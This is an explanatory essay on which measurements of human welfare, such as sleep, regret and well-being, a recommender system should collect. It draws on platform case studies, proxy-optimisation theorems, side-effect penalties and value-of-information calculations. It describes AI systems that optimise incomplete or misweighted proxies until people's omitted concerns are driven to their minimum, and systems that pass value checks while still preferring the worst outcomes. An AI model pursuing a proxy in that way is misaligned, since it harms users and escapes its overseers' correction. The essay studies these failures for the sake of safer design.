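# Deciding what an AI system should be able to observe about human welfare

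## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Deciding what an AI system should be able to observe about human welfare means choosing which facts about people's lives to measure, and who or what should receive the measurements. A video recommender or a chat assistant affects people's sleep, friendships, knowledge and mood. The system can take these into account only if it, or the people who oversee it, receives some measurement of them, and every measurement requires money, effort or some loss of privacy. No single field studies the whole choice. Decision analysts have worked out how to estimate the value of a piece of information, engineers how to place a limited number of sensors, and AI safety researchers what happens to concerns that an objective leaves out. The staff of large platforms have learned a good deal by trial and error.

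Video recommendation is a well-documented case. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes how the company's measurements changed. By 2011 YouTube had learned that people often click on a video and then do not watch it, so in 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time did not measure whether the time was well spent. A YouTube engineer admits in the account that he stayed up late watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of the time. The company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. YouTube's current help page mentions 80 billion pieces of information a day, and the main ones it lists are watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, other negative feedback and satisfaction surveys, but not sleep.

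A simpler recommender might receive only clicks and watch time. If a viewer starts a fifth video at half past midnight, the log is the same whether the viewer is enjoying a free evening or meant to be asleep at eleven. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the log leaves out. The study followed 21 people for a week and collected regret ratings after 1,445 social media sessions. Session length correlated only weakly with regret (r = 0.20, or about 4% of the variation). The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent correlated much more strongly (r = 0.48). Sessions between midnight and ten in the morning drew about 0.3 points more regret on a seven-point scale than daytime sessions of equal length, though the plausible range ran from almost zero to almost 0.6. The sample was small and mostly undergraduates,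 and participants reported the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so a passing mood may have raised both. Session length came from the phone's log, so its weak correlation with regret does not have that problem.

A *welfare attribute* is something that matters to people and that a system can affect, such as sleep or an evening without regret. A *signal* is any measurement that carries information about a welfare attribute. The designers start with a list of possible signals, each with a cost. They choose which signals to collect and who or what receives each one.

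The recipient is easy to forget because a company may already hold a signal that nobody consults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's assessment disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. An app can easily log both. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok called it "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

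### Three roles for a signal

A signal serves as a *policy input* when the system receives it while choosing an action. For example, on YouTube, the video a person is watching is the main signal for what to play next.

An *objective term* is a signal that designers train or instruct the system to increase or decrease. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. A small box under some videos shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the ranking model learns from the answers which videos to place higher.

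A *held-out measure* is one that the system's overseers can see but nobody optimises the system on. YouTube holds out some of its star ratings. It trains a model on the others to predict how any viewer would rate any video, then checks the predictions against the held-out ratings. This check shows only how accurate the predictions are. To find out whether star ratings are a good guide to how people's evenings went, the overseers would need another signal, such as a sleep diary.

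Platform staff use looser language. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that "maximising" a metric can mean four different things: a goal for the whole company, a team's goal over six to twelve months, a test that decides within a week or two whether to launch a feature, or a term in the ranking formula. Only the term in the formula is plainly an objective term. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note in *What are you optimizing for?* that designers can use the same measure during training, when they decide on launches, or when the system serves its recommendations. Launch decisions fall in between. If staff ship only the changes that raise a metric, they are optimising the system for it by hand, so the metric is no longer fully held out.

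The right answer can differ by role. To use sleep as a policy input, a recommender would need a reading from each viewer every night, so every viewer would have to wear a device and share intimate data. Using sleep as an objective term would take fewer readings, perhaps just enough to train a predictor, but it would reward the system for anything that improves the readings, whether or not anyone rests better. Using sleep as a held-out measure might require only a panel of paid volunteers, provided the effect is large enough to detect in a panel of that size. A designer could sensibly reject the first two uses and use sleep only as a held-out measure.

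An input also does not determine what a system will use it for. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Time spent on such videos may well be a sign of low mood. If the Commission is right, the system responds to that sign by recommending more of these videos.

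### What the available signals reveal and miss

Some signals come from *elicitation* (asking people), and others come from *instrumentation* (building and running a way to measure them without having to ask each time).

| Signal | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (clicks, watch time, shares) | What every user does, at little extra cost | Why they did it and whether they are glad |
| Volunteered ratings (likes, dislikes) | A judgement on one item | Everyone who never presses the button |
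| Item-level survey (a question about one post, video or reply) | A judgement from people the platform picked | Effects that build up over many items |
| User-level survey (a question about overall experience or well-being) | Satisfaction, mood, loneliness, opinions | Which item or feature made the difference |
| Physical sensors | Movement, heart rate, an estimate of sleep | What the reading means to the person |
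| Administrative records (employment, crime, health) | Outcomes outside the app | How people feel, and often which system had a part in it |

Behavioural data dominates in practice because there is so much of it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) puts the difference in volume between behavioural data and surveys or paid annotation at many orders of magnitude. Kuaishou, for example, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer.

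Plentiful data can still mislead. If older people read more slowly, the time they spend on a page will overstate how much they liked it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) raises the broader concern that high-volume behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions and under-represent what people would choose on reflection. More detailed logs can partly correct for this. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analysed 34,000 phone screenshots and found that people's regret depended on their intention when opening the app, the time they spent there and how much of that time went on recommended content. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, the choice of app made no clear difference to regret. But few people would want a company to keep continual screenshots of their phone.

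Volunteered ratings come from whoever feels like giving them, and a minority of users usually supplies most of them. The great advantage of a survey is that it can go to a random sample. It can also clarify what a rating refers to. As Cunningham and colleagues observe, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. But survey answers depend on wording. Asking people whether a post makes them angry gets noticeably different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Surveys also require patience from respondents. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research news service whose team valued surveys as a way to hear from readers who seldom click and to ask about slow effects, such as whether readers develop new interests. Very few of those readers engaged with the weekly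 questionnaires, although the team had tried to keep them short.

So far, sensors have added little to predictions of whether a late-night viewer will regret watching. Ahmed and colleagues gave participants an $80 smartwatch and tried to predict, before each session, whether the person would regret it more than usual. They scored a model by how often it ranked a more-regretted session above a less-regretted one, so guessing would score 0.5. Phone data alone scored 0.732, and phone and watch data together scored 0.740. One week of data from a cheap watch can't settle how useful sensors are, but a designer who had paid for these watches would have gained very little accuracy.

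Administrative records have the longest history. Governments long used employment, low crime and prosperity as stand-ins for well-being, and have more recently added questions about how people judge their own lives. Records do not depend on a survey respondent's mood, but they tend to arrive late, and many things besides a recommender affect the unemployment rate.

### Accounts of welfare

Which of these signals are useful depends partly on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three families into which philosophers usually sort theories of welfare. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, which makes reports of how people feel at the time the natural signal. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because choices are easier to record than pleasure is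 to measure and compare. If the view is right, a click seems to be real evidence of welfare. Derek Parfit's addiction case shows a problem with simply counting satisfied desires. Someone takes a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. A log of doses would record a satisfied desire every day, but it is hard to believe that the drug makes this person's life better. More refined desire theories give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, which favours asking them what they want on reflection over logging their behaviour. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. YouTube leans this way when it declines to promote videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even to viewers who report being very satisfied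 with them. A designer who agrees needs a signal about accuracy, which satisfaction surveys don't provide.

### Prior, posterior and expected utility

Comparing signals requires a few terms from probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers regret 30% of sessions that run past midnight. That figure is the *prior*, the probability assigned before seeing a signal. Suppose also that the app asks people at the start how long they mean to stay, and that they overrun in 60% of the sessions they later regret and in 20% of the rest. Out of 100 late sessions, 18 are overruns that end in regret (60% of 30) and 14 are overruns that do not (20% of 70). The probability that a viewer who has overrun will regret the session is therefore 18 out of 32, or about 56%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the signal.

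*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and *expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose playing another video is worth +2 if the viewer does not regret the session and −3 if they do, and suggesting a stop is worth 0. Under the prior, another video has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so the system should play it. Under the posterior for a viewer who has overrun, its expected utility is about −0.8, so the system should suggest stopping. The values +2 and −3 come from an account of welfare and cannot be derived from data about overruns.

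### A recommender with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small model of a recommender system whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure using clicks or watch time. Engagement quality and diversity take real effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

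The designers' utility is the sum of the four, *U* = *s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub> + *s*<sub>C</sub> + *s*<sub>D</sub>, with the letters in the order just given. The system cannot raise all four without limit, because users' attention and screen space are limited. The model represents these limits by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The best attainable state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Equal weights are a simplification, and revenue reflects the platform's interest more than anyone's welfare, so a user might weight the four attributes quite differently.

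The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, when diversity and community well-being are both high. The designers then give it a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for everything they care about. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality. It omits diversity, which the designers could have measured with extra effort, and community well-being, which they could hardly measure at all. The system pursues this proxy without revision, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any such incomplete goal eventually does the designers more harm than good.

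## What happens to a human concern the objective leaves out

To prove that an incomplete goal eventually does harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility, *U*, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A second function, *C*, represents scarce resources such as users' attention, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Since *C* also rises with every attribute, having more of one eventually means having less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

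The designers give the system a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, and pushes the proxy score towards the highest value it can reach. The model has no measurement error and no way to fake a score (gaming a signal that the objective does include is a separate problem), so any harm comes from what the objective omits.

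### Why omitted attributes fall

By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if the state settles, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. Suppose the recommender has settled while content diversity is still above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly would free some attention, which the system could use to raise advertising revenue. The proxy score would go up, because it counts revenue but not diversity. The system could therefore still improve its score, so it would not have settled there. The argument holds however small the gain in revenue.

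The four-attribute recommender shows what this does to utility. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and community well-being start at 7 (these values are invented). This uses the whole budget for the sum of squares (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a utility of 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. If the system raises these two by equal amounts and lowers the other two equally to stay within the budget, it passes through the following states.

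| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and community well-being (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete proxy raises utility, as the designers hoped. Utility peaks when all four attributes are at 5, the best attainable state, and then falls. The proxy score rises in every row, so staff who saw only revenue and engagement quality would have no sign that utility had peaked. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy gains 0.14 and utility loses almost 1.9.

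Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because the system would still end with the mentioned pair at 7.07 and the other pair at zero. Adding a third attribute would help. If the designers also measure diversity and include it in the proxy, the three mentioned attributes end at 5.77 each and utility ends at 17.3. That is below 20 but above the starting point, even though the objective still omits community well-being.

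### When the loss has no limit

The damage in this example stops because attributes cannot fall below zero. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows the effect of this lower bound in a smaller example. Utility is happiness, *x*, plus beauty, *y*, and the resource limit is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone can never push it above about 4.3, however much beauty it gives up. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the system ends with a utility of about 4.25. Utility falls to about −5.7 if the lower bound is −10, and to about −95.7 if it is −100.

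Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the exact condition for losses of this kind. For every level of utility *u*, however low, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a utility of at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. This means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or takes utility below *u*. If the condition holds, then for any *u*, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough lower bound on that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually takes utility down to *u* or below.

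The proof reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Because the collection is compact, some state in it has the collection's highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower the omitted attribute slightly to raise a mentioned one, if the lower bound allows it. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than anything in the collection, so it must lie outside, where utility is below *u*. A system that keeps approaching the highest possible proxy score eventually scores above every state in the collection and stays outside it. Conversely, if the collection is unbounded in some direction, a proxy exists that sends the system in that direction while utility keeps returning to *u* or more.

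The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The tenth hour of video adds less to someone's life than the first, and each further hour displaces something more valuable.

Neth argues that compactness does not quite capture when proxies fail. A lower bound can prevent failure even when compactness holds. In Neth's example, the system starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 and ends slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a floor, although a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth's alternative, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When both conditions hold, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today.

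This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender does not meet it, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else would be better than the starting state. Yet the two-attribute proxy still does harm, since it takes both omitted attributes to zero. But Actual Balance has a practical advantage over compactness, because designers can try to judge it without a numerical scale of utility. For each attribute they plan to omit, they need to ask whether losing all of it would leave people worse off than now, no matter what they got in return. The answer is plainly yes for sleep, but it could well be no for the variety of videos in a single app.

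Neth also calculates the loss from leaving attributes out. In the recommender example, a system that maximised the full objective would reach 20 units of utility, while the two-attribute proxy ends at 14.1. If those were the only two choices, it would be worth sacrificing up to about 5.9 units to measure and optimise everything. The proxy ends only about 1.9 units below the original ranking.

These theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. A real recommender may still be far from that point when its owners replace the ranking formula. The table suggests why this matters, since a company that stopped anywhere before the fifth row would have benefited its users.

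### Which attributes to mention, and when to switch

In an extended version of the model, the designers can revise the objective. They look at the state at regular intervals and either send the system a new proxy or switch it off. This alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In the worst case, the system destroys a vast amount of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue before anyone can react, and the proxy score still goes up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Proposition 3) that the best gain the designers can guarantee against such a system is zero, which they get by switching it off immediately.

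They then assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. The designers can then choose which attributes to include in the proxy by their *sensitivity*, an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal use of resources, or (∂*U*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*) / (∂*C*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*). Sensitivity measures how much good one more unit of the scarce resource does when spent on that attribute.

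In the recommender example, adding one unit of any attribute adds one unit of utility and uses up 2*s<sub>i</sub>* of the budget, so the attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*s<sub>i</sub>*). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and community well-being, so a unit of the budget adds seven times as much utility when used on the first pair. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1. If the system continues until revenue and engagement quality reach 6, the order reverses, and their sensitivity is 0.08 while that of the other two is 0.13.

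By Theorem 3, the proxy should therefore include the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities. Any gain in that proxy by an efficient system then also increases utility, because resources move only from less useful places to more useful ones. This guarantee holds only close to the current state, so the designers have to recalculate as the state changes. Proposition 4 shows that utility improves at every step of this process if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers check, and if the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all tied.

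A tie can occur before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the proxy has room for two attributes and the recommender has reached 4, 4, 4 and 7.21, with a utility of 19.2. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the guarantee no longer applies, although a utility of 20 is still attainable. The procedure in Proposition 5 avoids this problem by including the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy together and holding the rest constant. The recommender first trades one of the attributes at 4 against the one at 7.21 until both reach 5.83, which raises utility to 19.7. A second trade, between 4 and 5.83, brings both of those attributes to 5, and a third does the same for the remaining two. Under the model's assumptions, this procedure always converges on the best state.

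Neth objects that the procedure assumes the original problem is already solved. Designers use a proxy because they can't measure everything, yet to rank sensitivities they have to know the level of every attribute and what a little more of it would be worth. Neth is right about the full procedure, but measuring something well enough to check on it is much easier than measuring it well enough to train on it. To decide when to stop pushing for more revenue, the recommender's designers need to know roughly when community well-being has become the scarcer good. They might learn this from an occasional survey of a sample, even if the survey could never supply a term for the ranking formula. The rule therefore requires held-out measures of the attributes left out of the objective.

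Neth suggests an even less demanding version, in which we run the best available proxy, watch only whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop when it gets worse. This could work with a single broad held-out measure. It can fail if the damage shows up late, or if something else causes the decline. For example, a drop in users' reported well-being during an economic slump is weak evidence about the effects of the ranking formula.

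### Holding the omitted attributes constant

Another remedy is to leave the objective incomplete but forbid the system from changing anything the objective omits. If the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in utility (Proposition 2), because nothing else has changed.

This protection can also block improvements. In the recommender example, diversity and community well-being start at 7 and together use 98 of the budget's 100 units. If the system has to keep them there, revenue and engagement quality can contribute at most 2 to utility between them, and utility stays at 16. The rule prevents the fall to 14.1 but also the rise to 20. It would allow improvements only if the original ranking were wasting attention.

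The system must also be able to detect what its objective leaves out. A recommender cannot keep community well-being constant unless it has a measure of well-being and a model of how its recommendations affect it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, make this point about most of the methods they survey for avoiding side effects, which here means changes in attributes that the objective does not mention. These methods depend on how well the system represents its surroundings, and designers often include only the features relevant to the task. An attribute left out of the objective may therefore still need a signal that the policy receives as input.

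A system can also detect a change without having any information that people dislike it. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that registers a scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that people mind scratches. Similarly, a recommender could accurately estimate when each viewer falls asleep without treating less sleep as worse. Someone has to supply that judgement, either by writing it into a penalty or by answering the system's questions. For cases where the system cannot represent the attribute at all, the survey describes how people can change the surroundings so that the system does less damage while pursuing the same task. A bedtime lock on a phone is a similar measure for late-night viewing.

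### Penalising side effects without knowing what people value

Several researchers have tried to avoid having to list human concerns. One family of methods penalises the system for moving the world away from a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing. Relative reachability, for example, measures disruption by checking which states the system can still reach. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and that the penalty may apply to every side effect, including those people would like. They also describe an attempt to infer preferences from the starting state, which assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is much more reasonable to assume of a tidy living room than of a teenager's viewing habits.

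*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes *attainable utility preservation*, a method in which the system loses reward when its ability to carry out a range of auxiliary tasks changes. Spilling paint on a factory floor would interfere with many possible tasks, so the penalty discourages it even if the objective doesn't mention paint. Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary tasks were random and carried no information about what people wanted. The experiments used small grid worlds and larger environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules. The hope is that a system that stays able to pursue many goals also stays able to pursue the right one after a correction.

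The method protects the system's abilities but not those of the people around it, so it leaves human welfare partly unprotected. A recommender that keeps someone up until two in the morning loses none of its ability to recommend videos. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier work for this and proposes rewarding the system partly for the returns that others can expect in future. It also questions whether avoiding side effects is the right aim, quoting Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

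Suppose a change to a feed would raise one viewer's expected welfare from 10 to 14 and lower another's from 10 to 8, and the system gives both equal weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues test a reward for average expected welfare, which the change would raise from 10 to 11. They also test a version that counts only losses. It scores the first viewer at 10 and the second at 8, so the change would lower the average from 10 to 9. A penalty on any departure from the baseline would apply even to the first viewer's gain.

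| Method | What the system must sense or model | Treatment of a welcome side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold omitted attributes constant | Every omitted attribute | Forbids it |
| Penalise distance from a baseline | Every feature in the distance measure | Penalises it |
| Preserve attainable utility | Its own ability to do auxiliary tasks | Penalises it if those abilities change |
| Count only others' losses | How outcomes affect others' welfare | Ignores it |
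| Reward others' expected welfare | How outcomes affect others' welfare | Rewards it |

The more a method allows for good changes, the more information about people it requires. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the system already has a probability distribution over how well off others would be in each outcome. A platform would have to solve the measurement problem to obtain anything like that distribution. Penalties that require less information may suit a robot in a warehouse, where most unplanned changes are bad. They suit a recommender poorly, because its purpose is to change what people see and know, and its worst effects may be slow ones on health or thinking, which this line of research has hardly studied.

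### How much an objective has to contain

If omissions are so dangerous, designers might try to write an objective that leaves nothing out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information this would take for a very capable system that its designers reward for outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold lies between the value of uninformed behaviour, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary objective. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least

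(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here *p* is the chance that a capable system aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it grows as the score from an arbitrary objective sinks further below the safety threshold. The factor 1/*p* arises because knowing one safe outcome is little use if the system can't reach it. The objective has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

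Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe objective impractically large. That estimate is looser than the theorem, in which *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to write one down. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.01 for an arbitrary objective and a *p* of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The bound becomes astronomically large if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

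The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is not true of human welfare. If four hours of sleep leaves someone miserable, four and a quarter probably will too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, but still treat the groups as unrelated. They argue that the bound remains large, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

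Language models might already hold much of the necessary information. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which presents related lower bounds, one participant argued that training a model on text first does not avoid the bound, because the model still has to receive the bits at some stage. Another replied that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and that some bits are far easier to obtain than others. A forum post, *Alignment Is Proven Tractable* (2026), goes further, claiming that people can now convey both their words and their actual preferences to a computer. This is partly right, since any current chat assistant can explain why sleep matters. But general knowledge of what people value doesn't include the fact that a particular viewer meant to be asleep at eleven, and more training text won't supply it. Turner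 adds the older caution that a system may have accurate information about what people want and still pursue the objective it has.

A second result by Marklund and colleagues is more encouraging. They add a penalty for straying from a harmless default policy, which limits how hard the system optimises. Under a mild condition, they prove that some proxy with arbitrarily little information can then beat uninformed behaviour, provided the limit is strict enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already impose similar limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, or stop training early. Similarly, the crude two-attribute proxy in the recommender example works perfectly if the system stops at a proxy score of 10. However, the theorem does not specify where to stop, and the stopping point cannot be worked out from the proxy score. To find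 it, someone has to monitor diversity and community well-being, or at least some overall measure of how users are doing.

Attributes still need to be watched even when the objective includes all of them. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit attributes from proxies that include them all in too simple a form, such as an unweighted sum when some things matter more than others. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that increase with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind leads the system there. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more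 meals.

In the recommender example, wrong weights do little harm until they are very wrong. If the objective includes all four attributes but counts revenue double, utility still rises from 16 to 18.9. If revenue counts a little over four times as much as the others, utility ends below where it started. With a weight of ten, it ends at 12.8, which is worse than if the objective had omitted diversity and community well-being. A company that adds a token well-being term to a formula dominated by revenue may therefore improve the outcome very little.

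Cross and colleagues prove that bad objectives of this kind exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also examine a more familiar safeguard, checking that the system's values agree with people's on a sample of situations. They show that in a continuous world, a system can pass any such check, however strict, and still give its highest score to the state people consider worst, because the disagreement can be confined to a region so small that the sample misses it. In their informal account, *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, they mention that a limit on disagreement in every possible state would exclude the most severe cases, but they doubt that anyone could enforce one.

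## How much a single signal is worth

Monitoring an attribute has a cost even if the system never optimises it, so designers must judge whether each signal is worth having. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to calculate a signal's value in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's earlier theory of information depends only on probabilities, so losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision-maker also has to count the consequences. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from seeing a signal before deciding, not counting the cost of the signal.

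Howard began with an imaginary clairvoyant who can reveal the true state of the world. Write θ for the unknown state, *a* for an action and *U*(*a*, θ) for the utility of taking that action in that state. Then

value of perfect information = E<sub>θ</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*, θ)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>θ</sub>[*U*(*a*, θ)]

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The last term is the best that a decision-maker can do by choosing one action now. In the term before it, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. That term is still an average, because nobody knows in advance what the clairvoyant will reveal.

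Real signals give only a clue to the state. For a signal *y*, such as a survey result,

value of imperfect information = E<sub>*y*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>θ</sub>[*U*(*a*, θ) | *y*]] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>θ</sub>[*U*(*a*, θ)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The decision-maker now chooses the best action under the posterior that each possible result would produce. No signal about θ can be worth more than perfect information about θ, so the first formula gives a quick upper limit. If a proposed survey costs more than the clairvoyant would be worth, nobody needs to work out how accurate the survey is.

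### A feed change that might do harm

Suppose a platform is considering a change to its feed. The change has a 0.7 probability of doing no harm and gaining 10 units of utility, and a 0.3 probability of damaging users' well-being and losing 40. (All the numbers are invented.) The expected utility of launching is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Not launching is worth 0, so without further information the platform should not launch.

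With perfect information, the platform would launch the change only if it were harmless. That is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the platform should pay no more than 7 for any survey about this change.

Suppose a survey of trial users is right 80% of the time, whether or not the change is harmful. The table compares it with a survey that is right 60% of the time.

| Survey and answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of harm after it | Expected utility of launching | Best choice |
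|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, "no harm" | 62% | 9.7% | 5.2 | Launch |
| 80%, "harm" | 38% | 63% | −21.6 | Don't launch |
| 60%, "no harm" | 54% | 22% | −1.1 | Don't launch |
| 60%, "harm" | 46% | 39% | −9.6 | Don't launch |

With the better survey, the platform launches 62% of the time and gains an average of 5.2 when it does, so the survey is worth 3.2. The weaker survey is worth nothing, even though a "no harm" answer lowers the probability of harm from 30% to 22%. Launching makes sense only if that probability is below 20%, so the platform wouldn't launch with either answer, just as it wouldn't without the survey. In this example, a survey starts to have value when its accuracy passes 12/19, or about 63%.

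An accurate signal is therefore not necessarily a valuable one. A broken survey that always returned "no harm" would be right about 70% of such changes and worth nothing. A survey's value also depends on which errors it makes. Suppose one survey catches 95% of harmful changes but raises a false alarm for 40% of harmless ones. It is right about 70% of the time and worth 3.6. Another survey catches only 60% of harmful changes but raises false alarms for just 5% of harmless ones. It is right about 84% of the time but worth only about 1.9, because missing a harmful change is four times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

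In Howard's own example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much (27/96 against 1/96) because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract. Learning both is worth 29/96, more than the sum of the separate values. Two surveys that are worthless alone can likewise be worth something together.

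### Why free information should not hurt

No survey in the example has a negative value. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a decision-maker who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to an unpublished proof by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

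The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the amount that answer *k* contributes to the expected utility of action *j*. Then

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*).

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action for each answer, while on the right they have to pick one action for all the answers. The left side can't be smaller, because the decision-maker can always ignore the answer. For the 80% survey, launching contributes 3.2 through the "no harm" answer and −8.2 through the "harm" answer, while not launching contributes 0 through both. Choosing an action for each answer therefore yields 3.2 + 0 = 3.2, and the best single action, not launching, yields 0. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the answer, as with the 60% survey.

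Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker learns an answer with certainty. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to evidence that only makes an answer more or less probable. Other assumptions are harder to remove, and several could fail on a platform.

Observation must not change the outcomes themselves. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning who the villain is would be free, but it would spoil the novel. Similarly, asking people every night whether they regret their evening might make some evenings worse.

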